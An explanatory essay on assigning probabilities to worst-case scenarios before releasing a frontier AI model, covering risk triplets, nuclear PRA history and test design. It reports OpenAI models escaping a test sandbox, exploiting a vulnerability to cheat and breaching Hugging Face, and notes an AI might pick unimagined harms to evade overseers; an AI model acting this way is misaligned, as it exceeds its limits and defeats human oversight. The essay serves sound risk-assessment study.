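# Assigning probabilities to worst-case scenarios before a frontier AI model is released

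## Severe scenarios, release decisions and the terms used for them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Before releasing one, its developer tests it and tries to judge what could go wrong once many people, some of them hostile, have access to it. This process, called pre-deployment evaluation, is meant to inform the release decision. In its issue brief *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, lists the usual methods: benchmarks, which score the model on a fixed set of tasks; red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers to find weaknesses; and controlled trials, which compare people who have the model with people who do not.

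Much of this work stays inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026). Outsiders take part largely by agreement, so the developer usually holds the evidence and decides whether to release the model. The British government's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after deployment, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* found no announced plan to make such testing compulsory. In the United States, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks federal agencies to design a voluntary scheme for early government access to some models and does not authorize a licensing requirement. The American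 testing centre has stopped publishing its research, and the big developers can limit private evaluators' access or do without them, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

The developer can release the model, release it with restrictions (such as allowing only vetted customers or switching off some functions), or delay the release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation non-profit METR, compared the safety policies of twelve developers and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment plans.

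Delaying a release carries its own risk, because a model can cause harm while it is still internal. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno's guide for the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The breach happened before anyone had to decide about releasing a product. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

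### Risk as a list of scenarios

The definition of risk that suits this decision comes from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, split the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer to the three together makes a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

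Here sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ is the damage. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) records that the nuclear power industry and its American regulator have made particular use of this definition, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies it to AI. Without the probabilities, the list describes only hazards. Kaplan and Garrick's example is the ocean, which is the same hazard to a rowboat and to the *Queen Elizabeth* but a much greater risk to the rowboat. A model that can write working attack code is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can access it and what defences they would face.

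A tail-risk scenario is an entry in the list that describes a course of events people think is unlikely but would cause severe harm, so its probability p is small and its consequence x is very large. Such entries are the reason for keeping the whole list instead of reporting only the expected loss, which is the sum of each probability multiplied by its consequence. Kaplan and Garrick call the formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates a rare disaster with a common nuisance whenever their products are equal.

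Take two imaginary models, X and Y. All the figures here are illustrations.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | About 1,000 separate incidents a year, each costing $100,000 | A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of one catastrophe costing $100 billion |
| Expected loss per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| Chance of losing over $1 billion in a year | Practically zero | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten years with no loss at all | Practically zero | 99% |

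An insurer or a compensation fund could cover the losses from Model X, which would nearly always total between $90 million and $110 million a year. The developer would also see about twenty incidents a week and could learn from them what to repair. Model Y would almost certainly cause no losses for a decade, but that record would be weak evidence about the true odds. If the chance of a loss were 1 in 100 a year, ten times the assumed chance, ten loss-free years would still occur about nine times in ten. The expected loss would then be $1 billion a year, and nobody would know it. For rare, severe losses, the average doesn't show how the harm is distributed, and it depends heavily on a probability that can barely be checked against experience.

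Kaplan and Garrick's remedy is to plot a curve showing, for every level of damage x, the total probability of all scenarios with damage of x or more. Model X's curve falls to nearly zero soon after $100 million, while Model Y's starts very low and stays flat up to $100 billion. The curves cross, so neither model is riskier at every level of damage. Which to prefer depends on the benefits and the alternatives. Kaplan and Garrick hold that a risk can be acceptable only as part of an option that someone has compared with the other options.

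### Capability, propensity, safeguards and harm

Very few tests measure p or x directly. Most measure something further back, and it helps to keep four things apart.

Capability is what the model can do when testers try hard to bring it out. Propensity is what it tends to do, including things nobody asked for. Safeguards are the barriers around the model, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. Harm is what happens to people and property. The Hugging Face breach involved all four. OpenAI's models could exploit a previously unknown vulnerability (capability); they did so to cheat on their test (propensity); the isolated environment did not contain them (safeguards); and another company suffered an intrusion (harm). A cybersecurity benchmark run the week before could have revealed the capability without resolving questions about the other three.

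A model that passes a test of skill may seldom use that skill unprompted, or may use it unreliably, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. A tester who sees only a refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore separates maximal capability evaluations, which testers run before guardrails are added and with every reasonable aid, from safeguard evaluations, which they run afterwards. It is also easier to show that safeguards fail than that they work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition whose entrants found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 commercial systems, and cautions more generally that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

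Whether a capable, willing and unguarded model leads to catastrophe also depends on conditions outside the model. CSIS pictures an actor on a ladder below a gate, which is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for that actor. The rungs are skills, money, materials and access, some of which the actor already has. A model may add rungs. For example, it can draft propaganda and explain uranium enrichment, but it can't supply a trusted audience or centrifuges. To connect the rungs to actual harm, an analyst has to trace a causal chain from the model's properties through its users' behaviour to the damage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) considers this practice still young compared with its counterparts in other dangerous industries.

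Uplift is the difference a model makes to what an actor can do, measured against what the same actor could achieve without it (the no-AI comparator). The Frontier Model Forum describes the standard design for measuring uplift, in which one group works through the steps of a biological protocol with the model and another does so with web search only. The difference between the groups' results indicates the added risk.

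Two results reported by CSIS show that how much a model helps depends on the task. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But writing a protocol is only one step, and in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing the multistage work itself. That trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and a trial of its size can miss a modest effect.

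Interpreting an odds ratio also requires knowing the comparator group's success rate. In a hypothetical case where 20 percent of that group succeed, 4.7 times the odds means that about 54 percent succeed with the model, but if only 2 percent of the group succeed, it means about 9 percent do with the model.

How much a model appears to help someone cause harm can depend as much on the baseline as on the model itself. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots were common. CSIS instead considers what a model adds to the tools an actor already has, which may now include other companies' models. Suppose 10 percent of novices succeed at some harmful task with no AI, 25 percent with a rival's released model and 30 percent with the new one. The new model's uplift is 20 percentage points over no AI, but 5 over what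 people can already get. A developer that reports only the smaller figure can describe each release's uplift as marginal, even if the total over several releases is large.

Developers' safety frameworks mostly tie their commitments to capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or hold the model back. METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve policies it compared in December 2025. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) discusses the alternative, a stated limit on the likelihood and size of the harm itself. Testers can check a model against a capability threshold with existing tests. A risk threshold is closer to what the public cares about, but applying one requires estimating p and x.

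### Chance, missing knowledge and missing scenarios

Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one query in a million. Whether the next query produces such an answer is a matter of chance, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty. Now suppose the testers do not know whether the rate is one in a million or one in ten thousand. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty. Further testing reduces epistemic uncertainty but not aleatory uncertainty.

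Kaplan and Garrick's definition distinguishes "frequency", which is how often something happens in repeated trials, real or imagined, from "probability", which is a degree of belief. An analyst who does not know a scenario's frequency φᵢ can replace the single number pᵢ in the triplet with a probability curve pᵢ(φᵢ) over the frequency's possible values. The single risk curve then becomes a family of curves. The analyst can say, for instance, "I am 90 percent confident that a loss this large happens no more often than once in 500 years", which states separately how rare the event is and how sure the analyst is of that rarity.

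Some people doubt that anyone can honestly draw such a curve when the evidence is very thin. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described what is now called Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot put odds on them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that with frontier AI, nobody can complete the list either. They contrast this with medicine, where a regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does, and lacks only the rate. Frontier AI may cause harms that nobody has described yet. Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophic events into those that have occurred, those that someone has imagined but that have not occurred, and those that nobody has imagined. Agents that break out of a test environment to cheat on the test have belonged to the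 first group since July 2026.

Kaplan and Garrick answered the same complaint about nuclear reactors by adding a row called "other" to the list, for everything nobody had thought of. The analyst gives this row a probability like any other, starting from the fact that no such event has happened in all the years of operation so far. Those years provide some evidence for reactors of a familiar design, but an unreleased model has no operating years, and the record of its weaker predecessors is poor evidence about what it can do. Carpenter and colleagues go further, arguing that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when the set of outcomes is indeterminate.

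### Three scenarios

Three hypothetical scenarios put these differences to work.

In scenario A, the model gives a seriously harmful answer in ordinary traffic. This event is well defined once the developer has written down what counts as seriously harmful. It can recur, and testers can sample the model's answers as often as their resources allow, so it has a frequency they can try to estimate. The estimate is difficult because any test is much smaller than the traffic. If the model fails once in 100 million queries and receives a billion queries a day, it will fail about ten times a day, yet a test of 100,000 queries has a 99.9 percent chance of finding no failures (again, illustrative figures). The test queries must also resemble what real users will send, which the developer can only partly know in advance.

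In scenario B, criminals who use the model cause a single ransomware loss above $100 million within a year. The outcome is still precise, since it specifies a type of crime, a sum and a deadline, but testers cannot repeat the year many times to measure how often it happens. It depends partly on the model's skill at finding vulnerabilities, and partly on people whom the developer does not control. A capable gang might or might not adopt the model, its victim might or might not keep usable backups, and the attack might be noticed quickly or slowly. A loss of that size could also occur without the model, so the estimate needs a no-AI comparator for criminals as a whole. Even afterwards, investigators might disagree about whether the model made the difference or gave only minor help, such as editing the ransom note.

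In scenario C, autonomous agents cause large-scale damage by a route nobody has described. For A, the testers know what to sample, and for B they can at least name the links in the chain and argue about each. For C, they do not know which capability to measure, which propensity to watch for or which safeguard has to hold. They also cannot work on C directly, because once someone describes a route, it becomes a separate scenario like B, with links to estimate, and the undescribed routes remain in the row marked "other".

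## Deciding whether a scenario can be given a usable probability

A probability, or a range of probabilities, is usable if it comes with stated evidence and is narrow enough to help choose between the available decisions. How narrow it must be depends on the decision. Suppose, for illustration, that a release would bring benefits worth $200 million and the worst-case scenario would cost $100 billion. If the developer simply compares expected gains with expected losses, the two are equal when the scenario's probability is 1 in 500. An estimate of "between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000" is then usable, even though its upper end is 1,000 times its lower end, because the whole range is well below 1 in 500. An estimate of "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100" is much narrower, but it doesn't show whether the expected gains exceed the expected losses, because 1 in 500 falls inside the range. A developer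 that gives catastrophes extra weight would set a lower break-even probability and apply the same test.

People who work on AI risk disagree about how many severe scenarios can have such a number at all.

### The case for numbers

Probabilistic risk assessment breaks an accident into the events that lead to it, estimates the probability of each and combines them. Its supporters argue first that it lets others check the assumptions behind an estimate. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* presents one such framework, which requires assessors to write down their assumptions, reasoning and estimates. A critic has nothing to check if a developer writes only that "the ransomware risk is low", but can dispute either figure if the developer writes that about 40 gangs could use the model and that 5 percent of them will adopt it within a year (these figures are also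 illustrative).

Stating probabilities as numbers also makes disagreements easier to see. Two experts can both call an event "unlikely" when one means 1 in 10 and the other means 1 in 10,000. If they estimate each step of the scenario separately, they may find that they disagree about only one step, and they can then look for evidence about it.

A numerical probability can also be compared with a limit. A former ExxonMobil risk assessor gives an example in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with AI risk. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a single mission, but the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 in 100. If NASA had set its limit as "an acceptably low risk", nobody could have noticed that gap.

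The last argument for numbers is that a release decision implies a probability anyway. In the example above, a developer that releases the model acts as though the probability is below 1 in 500, whether or not anyone has written that down. The MIRI essay criticizes major AI companies because none has published a concrete estimate of its residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned against the launch. The paper argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise, contested and based on experts' qualitative judgement, but that there is no alternative to them when a choice cannot be avoided.

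This last argument is limited because the decision shows only what the developer is willing to bet, not that anyone has grounds for the bet. Writing down the implied number adds no evidence, but it does give the developer a reason to look for evidence of whether the true probability is above or below the balance point. PRA for AI lists likely difficulties in that search: estimates for scenarios without precedent are subjective, the method may miss unforeseen risks, and ready-made categories and examples may narrow the assessors' thinking.

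### The WASH-1400 report

Nuclear engineers had a similar dispute in the 1970s. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reactor safety had until then relied on conservative, qualitative rules. Engineers chose a set of accidents that the plant had to withstand, designed it with wide margins and added layers of defence. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that serious accidents were very unlikely. It began a three-year, $3 million study directed by the MIT professor Norman Rasmussen and the commission's Saul Levine, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, by the agency's historian, Thomas Wellock.

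Rasmussen's team used fault trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, such as the loss of cooling, and traces it back to the combinations of equipment failures that could produce it. If analysts know how often each part fails, they can calculate how often the whole system should fail. The results are realistic only if the data are sufficient and the engineers think of all the important combinations, which Wellock considers difficult for an accident that had never happened.

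The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which replaced the Atomic Energy Commission, published the study in 1975 as report WASH-1400. In its press release, the NRC said that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC appointed a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis.

The Lewis group praised the report's general method. It could not determine whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it believed the report greatly understated their margins of error. The data were inadequate for many parts of the calculation, and the analysts had been unable to quantify common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several safeguards that were supposed to work independently. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the report's executive summary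 and told Congress that it did not regard the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable (NRC, 1979).

Reviewers who thought WASH-1400 too pessimistic agreed that its error bars were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were 13 times too small.

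The NRC still allowed its staff to use the method for some relative and absolute estimates. They could compare the importance of different accident sequences if the cases were similar enough that gaps in the data did not invalidate the comparison. They could estimate the absolute probability that a subsystem would fail only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a conservative analysis. The NRC also told them to note how hard it is to be confident in probability estimates far below anything experience has tested.

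Two months later, an accident at Three Mile Island destroyed a reactor. WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, and both played a part. Commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was calling the method important for licensing reviews and for setting research priorities. The accident supported the study's account of what could go wrong, but it could not show whether one in five billion was the right figure, because a single event provides little evidence about a rate that low.

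The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) still uses probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) on terms close to those of 1979. In a 1995 policy statement, it committed to using PRA more, as far as methods and data allow and as a complement to the older design rules, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021). Criticism also continued, with the Union of Concerned Scientists objecting that risk assessments for nuclear plants assumed far fewer worker mistakes than operating experience showed.

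Early, poor estimates of AI risk may not improve the way reactor estimates did. The American Nuclear Society article warns that the method's eventual success has given histories of it a "narrative of inevitability". Rasmussen's team also had advantages that AI developers lack. It had failure data for at least some components, and a reactor stays much the same for decades, whereas a developer may replace a model within months.

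### Objections from past data, theory and judgement

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject probability estimates for human extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with past frequencies, a model of the mechanism, or personal judgement backed by a track record.

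Estimating a probability from past frequencies requires a reference class, a set of earlier cases similar enough to the new one. A car insurer, for example, uses the accidents of similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have proposed classes such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can learn nothing from these about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. They grant that the fit of a reference class is always a matter of degree, so their objection is weaker for scenarios that more closely resemble past cases. Scenario B has a reference class because criminals have been extorting money with ransomware for years, though the fit is imperfect because past attackers did not have the new model.

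Asteroid risk can be estimated by modeling the mechanism. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can infer how often large ones occur, and physics helps them estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns concern technological progress and governance. Defenders of numerical estimates can reply that fault trees were useful before anyone trusted their totals. This argument is reasonable for ransomware, because investigators know the usual stages of an attack and can study each one, but much weaker for extinction, because experts do not agree on what the stages would be.

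Without data or theory, forecasters have only their judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such forecasts are guesses. They point out that forecasts of extinction in one tournament differed by a factor of at least 100. They also argue that a good track record can't show which forecasters to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability of an event and another who does the same except that she never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster had the better score under the logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability each forecaster gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it would take around a trillion.

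Those figures are so large partly because only one event in a hundred in the example is rare enough for the two to differ. Checking only rare events can be much quicker. If a forecaster gives a 1 percent chance to each of 500 separate events and none of them happens, her estimates were almost certainly too high, since the chance of that result would be under 1 percent if they were right and the events were independent. Cybercrime provides many such events, including losses above various sums in various industries and years, whereas extinction is a single event after which nobody could score the forecast. The objection to track records is therefore decisive for extinction but only a serious practical difficulty for scenario B.

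Narayanan and Kapoor question extinction forecasts only as a basis for public policy, and say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects. A release decision is hard to classify as private or public, because a company makes it in private but the public bears much of the risk.

They advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of possible risks and do good even if the risk is negligible, and they conclude that governments should not restrict AI development. A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a sound policy should also do good if the risk is high. This objection doesn't make any estimate more reliable, but it does apply to developers. A company that dismisses an estimate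 of 1 percent as baseless needs some other basis for calling the same risk negligible.

### The objection that nobody can list the events

Carpenter, Ezell and their co-authors raise a problem that better data on known events would not solve. A probability measure requires outcomes that people can describe and distinguish. If nobody can describe some of the outcomes, nobody knows the full set whose probabilities must add up to one. They connect this with what the writer Nassim Taleb has called the Lucretius problem, the tendency to believe that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

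Besides Kaplan and Garrick's "other" row, one reply to the problem of an incomplete list of harms comes from medicine, which Carpenter and colleagues contrast with AI. They say medicine needed more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that made it possible to count the harms of drugs. The list of AI harms may become more complete in a similar way, but that does not help a developer that has to decide this month whether to release a model.

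As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group, experienced in insurance, estimate their probabilities and losses. They evidently think that a scenario can have a probability once someone has described it. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to scenario B or other specific kinds of misuse, but it does apply to scenario C and to any estimate of total risk. A developer that claims its model has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing any catastrophe has at best added up the probabilities of the catastrophes on its list.

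### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful estimate for a well-described event depends on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean "the argument is sound" (this A has nothing to do with scenario A). A risk report gives P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if its argument is sound. The reader wants P(X), which also has to cover the case where the argument fails:

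P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report claims a probability of one in a million. A reader is 99 percent confident in its argument and thinks that, if the argument is wrong, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00000099 + 0.00001 ≈ 0.000011

The reader's estimate is about 11 in a million, eleven times the report's figure, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. If the analysts refined their work until the report's figure was one in a billion, the reader's estimate would fall only to about 10 in a million.

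The correction matters mainly for tiny probabilities. If a report claims 5 percent, the reader is again 99 percent confident in its argument, and the probability would be 50 percent if the argument failed, the corrected estimate is 5.45 percent, which would change few decisions. When a report claims an extremely low probability, almost any value that could apply if the argument fails is higher. Ord and colleagues use this to answer the objection that extra uncertainty could just as well lower the estimate as raise it.

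To show how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals do, and not every serious flaw leads to a retraction. They also examine a safety argument that the chance of one kind of disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, was below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had around 30 steps. If the chance of a mistake at each step were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 percent, over a million times the claimed risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom later found a gap in the reasoning. Their corrected figure was reassuring, but the accelerator had already run for five years without its operators knowing about the flaw.

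Estimates of the risk from the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva were still smaller. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the machine would create a dangerous black hole. The paper argues that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far larger than the estimate itself.

Ord and colleagues advise looking for mistakes in three places: the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculations. Their example of a failed model comes from the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the relevant physics, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. In an AI risk estimate, the theory might be that benchmark scores reflect skills useful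 to criminals, and the model might be a sequence of steps in an attack. Checking the calculations would not reveal that the sequence omits the route criminals will take.

A second argument can help if it is independent of the first. In the worked example, suppose two independent arguments each support the one-in-a-million figure and each has a 1 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. If the chance of catastrophe when both are wrong is still one in a thousand, the total falls to about 1.1 in a million. Independence is hard to achieve in testing AI models. If two sets of tests both assume the testers have brought out everything the model can do, both will fail if it can do more. This is the common-cause problem that troubled the reviewers of WASH-1400.

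One weakness of the formula is that nobody has good evidence for P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues acknowledge is the hardest term to estimate. If it is 1 in 10 in the worked example instead of 1 in 1,000, the answer rises from 11 in a million to about 1 in 1,000. For most severe AI scenarios, the formula therefore cannot produce a better figure than the one in a report, but it can show that a claim of one in a million needs far more support than a claim of one in a hundred.

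### A procedure for sorting scenarios

The arguments on both sides are strongest for different scenarios, so it makes sense to sort the scenarios before estimating anything. The NRC's instructions of 1979, which tied absolute estimates to adequate data, suggest a procedure:

1. Can testers count the event in trials that resemble real use? If they can, they should estimate its frequency from the counts.
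2. If they cannot, can analysts split the event into steps and find some data on the steps that matter most? If they can, they should estimate the steps, combine them and report a range.
3. If neither is possible, the developer should treat the scenario as having no usable probability.

Scenario A, a seriously harmful answer in ordinary traffic, passes the first question because testers can sample the model's answers and count the harmful ones. If the rate that matters is too low to observe directly, they will need an argument to infer it from the counts, and that argument can be wrong in the way Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg describe.

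Scenario B, a single ransomware loss above $100 million, goes to the second question. Analysts can find records of past attacks and losses, and they can test how well the model performs the technical tasks in an attack, but they will find much less evidence on how many gangs would adopt the model. B probably has a usable range if plausible adoption figures change the final estimate by a factor of two. If they change it by a factor of a thousand, the range will probably extend to both sides of the balance point, in which case B has no usable probability, however good the data on the other steps.

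Even then, the developer may be able to compare its options, as the NRC allowed its staff to do with reactor designs. Suppose the risk is proportional to the number of gangs with access, and vetting customers would keep out nine in ten. Vetting would then cut the added risk by about 90 percent, whether that risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The comparison can help the developer choose between a restricted release and an open one, but it can't show that the restricted release is safe enough.

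Scenario C, damage by a route nobody has described, fails both questions. It stays on the list without a number, but the lack of a number is not evidence that the risk is small. Carpenter and colleagues add that an AI system working against its overseers might prefer harmful actions that humans have not imagined, because humans would be less prepared to detect them. If so, a developer that guards well against every known route could still face a substantial risk from unknown ones. The developer can study Scenario C through written scenarios and stress tests, or report separately how much evidence supports an outcome (belief) and how much leaves it possible (plausibility).

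The sorting can go wrong. In scenario A, one sign would be that the failure rate changes tenfold when testers use queries from a different month or in a different language. The original queries would then not represent the traffic, and testers would need to count failures in a new sample before anyone relied on the result.

For scenario B, two competent teams can separately split the event into steps, using the same evidence. If their estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, the choice of steps is determining the result. An estimate that barely changes when a new model performs far better on the relevant tests is also a warning sign, because it suggests that a guess about another step dominates the result. After release, an attack that skips a step the analysts thought necessary would show that their model of the scenario was incomplete, as the unexpected yield did at Castle Bravo.

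If someone assigns a probability to scenario C, colleagues can ask what finding would double or halve it. If the forecaster can't name one, the number isn't based on evidence.

Developers can also make the opposite mistake and say a scenario can't be estimated when useful data exist. The mistake becomes apparent when someone finds records for the important steps, when separate teams arrive at similar ranges, or when the event starts to recur. Before July 2026, developers might have said that nobody could estimate how often AI agents would break out of a test environment. Since the Hugging Face breach, they have at least one case to study and a reason to search their own test logs for failed attempts.

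Incentives can also distort decisions about which scenarios can be given a usable probability. The Atomic Energy Commission had a reason to want a reassuring number, and an AI developer with an alarming estimate has a reason to say that no estimate is possible. Outside testers can check the developer's decisions by sorting the same scenarios from the same evidence, but only if the developer shares it.

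## Pairing a baseline test with a tail-risk test

Testers must first choose the conditions under which to measure a scenario, and either a baseline test or a tail-risk test can mislead on its own. A baseline test examines the model in the form the public will get, under ordinary use. A tail-risk test examines it under the worst credible conditions, such as a skilled adversary, large resources or absent safeguards.

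For scenario B, the ransomware case, testers might build a simulated company network and count how often the model gains control of it. Suppose it succeeds in 1 percent of runs in the baseline test and in 60 percent of runs in the tail-risk test. The developer might conclude from the baseline test alone that the model is of little use to a gang, or from the tail-risk test alone that any customer could use it to take over a company. The two tests together show that some barrier keeps ordinary users from reaching a dangerous result, and the developer then has to find out what that barrier is and how well it will hold.

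### What stays the same in both tests

The gap between the two scores shows the effect of the test conditions only if everything else is the same. If the baseline task is to write a phishing email and the tail-risk task is to take over a network, the gap may come from the difference in difficulty. Testers therefore fix the scenario, the tasks and the scoring rule before either test begins. For scenario B, the rule might be that a run succeeds if the model obtains administrator control of the network within 48 hours. The scorers should not know which test a run came from, because many runs end in partial success and the scorers' expectations can affect how they grade them.

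"Worst credible conditions" also needs a written definition. Without one, a developer can dismiss a high score afterwards as unrealistic, or present a mild test as a worst case. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes describing the assumed adversary by six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organizational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly register their analysis plan before a trial. An entry for scenario B might read "ten people with professional hacking skills, $1 million and six months".

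The choice of tasks depends on how well experts understand the scenario. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes bottleneck assessments, which test a skill that experts think attackers lack, and threat simulations, which cover a large part of an attack from end to end. A bottleneck assessment is usually cheaper. If the model fails at an unavoidable step even under tail-risk conditions, its skill at the other steps matters much less, but this holds only if experts are right that attackers cannot avoid the step. A threat simulation doesn't rely on that assumption.

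Tasks should also vary in difficulty, because two tests reveal no gap if their scores are both near zero or both near 100 percent. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security testing company Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved 63 percent of the easy challenges and 39 percent of the hard ones in one of Irregular's test suites. The older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the easy challenges and 17 percent of the hard ones. Neither model solved any "elite" challenge, so a test made up only of those would have shown no difference between them.

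Finally, each test needs its own no-AI comparison. Suppose novices succeed 1 percent of the time without the model and 4 percent with it, while professionals go from 50 to 60 percent. The professionals gain more percentage points, but the novices' success rate quadruples. Which change adds more risk depends on how many novices and professionals are likely to try.

### Changing one condition at a time

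A jump from 1 to 60 percent does not show which of the worst-case conditions caused it. To find out, testers start from the baseline and change one condition at a time.

| Change from the baseline | What the decision-maker learns | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards off | Whether a low score came from inability or from refusals and filters | Little computing, but special access for outside testers and stronger containment |
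| Skilled users instead of novices | Whether the danger is confined to people who already have expertise | Specialists' time, often for weeks |
| Better tools | Whether software that users add to the model could make it more dangerous | Engineers' time to build and debug the tools |
| More attempts | Whether persistence makes up for unreliability | Computing costs that grow with every attempt |
| More computing per attempt | Whether the model failed only because the test stopped early | Longer and more expensive runs |
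| A version trained for the task | What an adversary who can retrain the model would gain | Expert data, specialist staff and possibly millions of dollars of computing |

Changing one condition at a time can miss those that matter only in combination. A larger computing budget achieves nothing if the model refuses at the first step, and switching off refusals achieves little if the run stops after ten minutes. Testers can find these combinations by also running the test with all six worst-case conditions in place, then restoring each ordinary condition separately. If restoring the safeguards lowers the score from 60 percent to 3 percent, while restoring the small budget lowers it only to 50 percent, the safeguards are a bigger barrier than the budget. This design needs 14 set-ups (the baseline, six with a single change, the full worst case, and six with a single condition restored), while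 testing every combination would take 64.

Two models with the same average success rate can solve different shares of tasks when given repeated attempts. Suppose a model succeeds in 20 percent of its attempts at a set of tasks. If it has a 20 percent chance on every task, ten independent attempts at each would solve about 89 percent of them. But if it always solves one task in five and never solves the others, ten attempts at each would still solve only 20 percent. Testers can tell these cases apart by repeating the same tasks.

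AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that standard evaluations cap the computing an AI agent can use and that raising the caps changes its measured capability. For example, in an AISI test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra's median time to a solution was 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A 24-hour limit would have turned at least half of its successes into failures.

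### Training a model for the worst case

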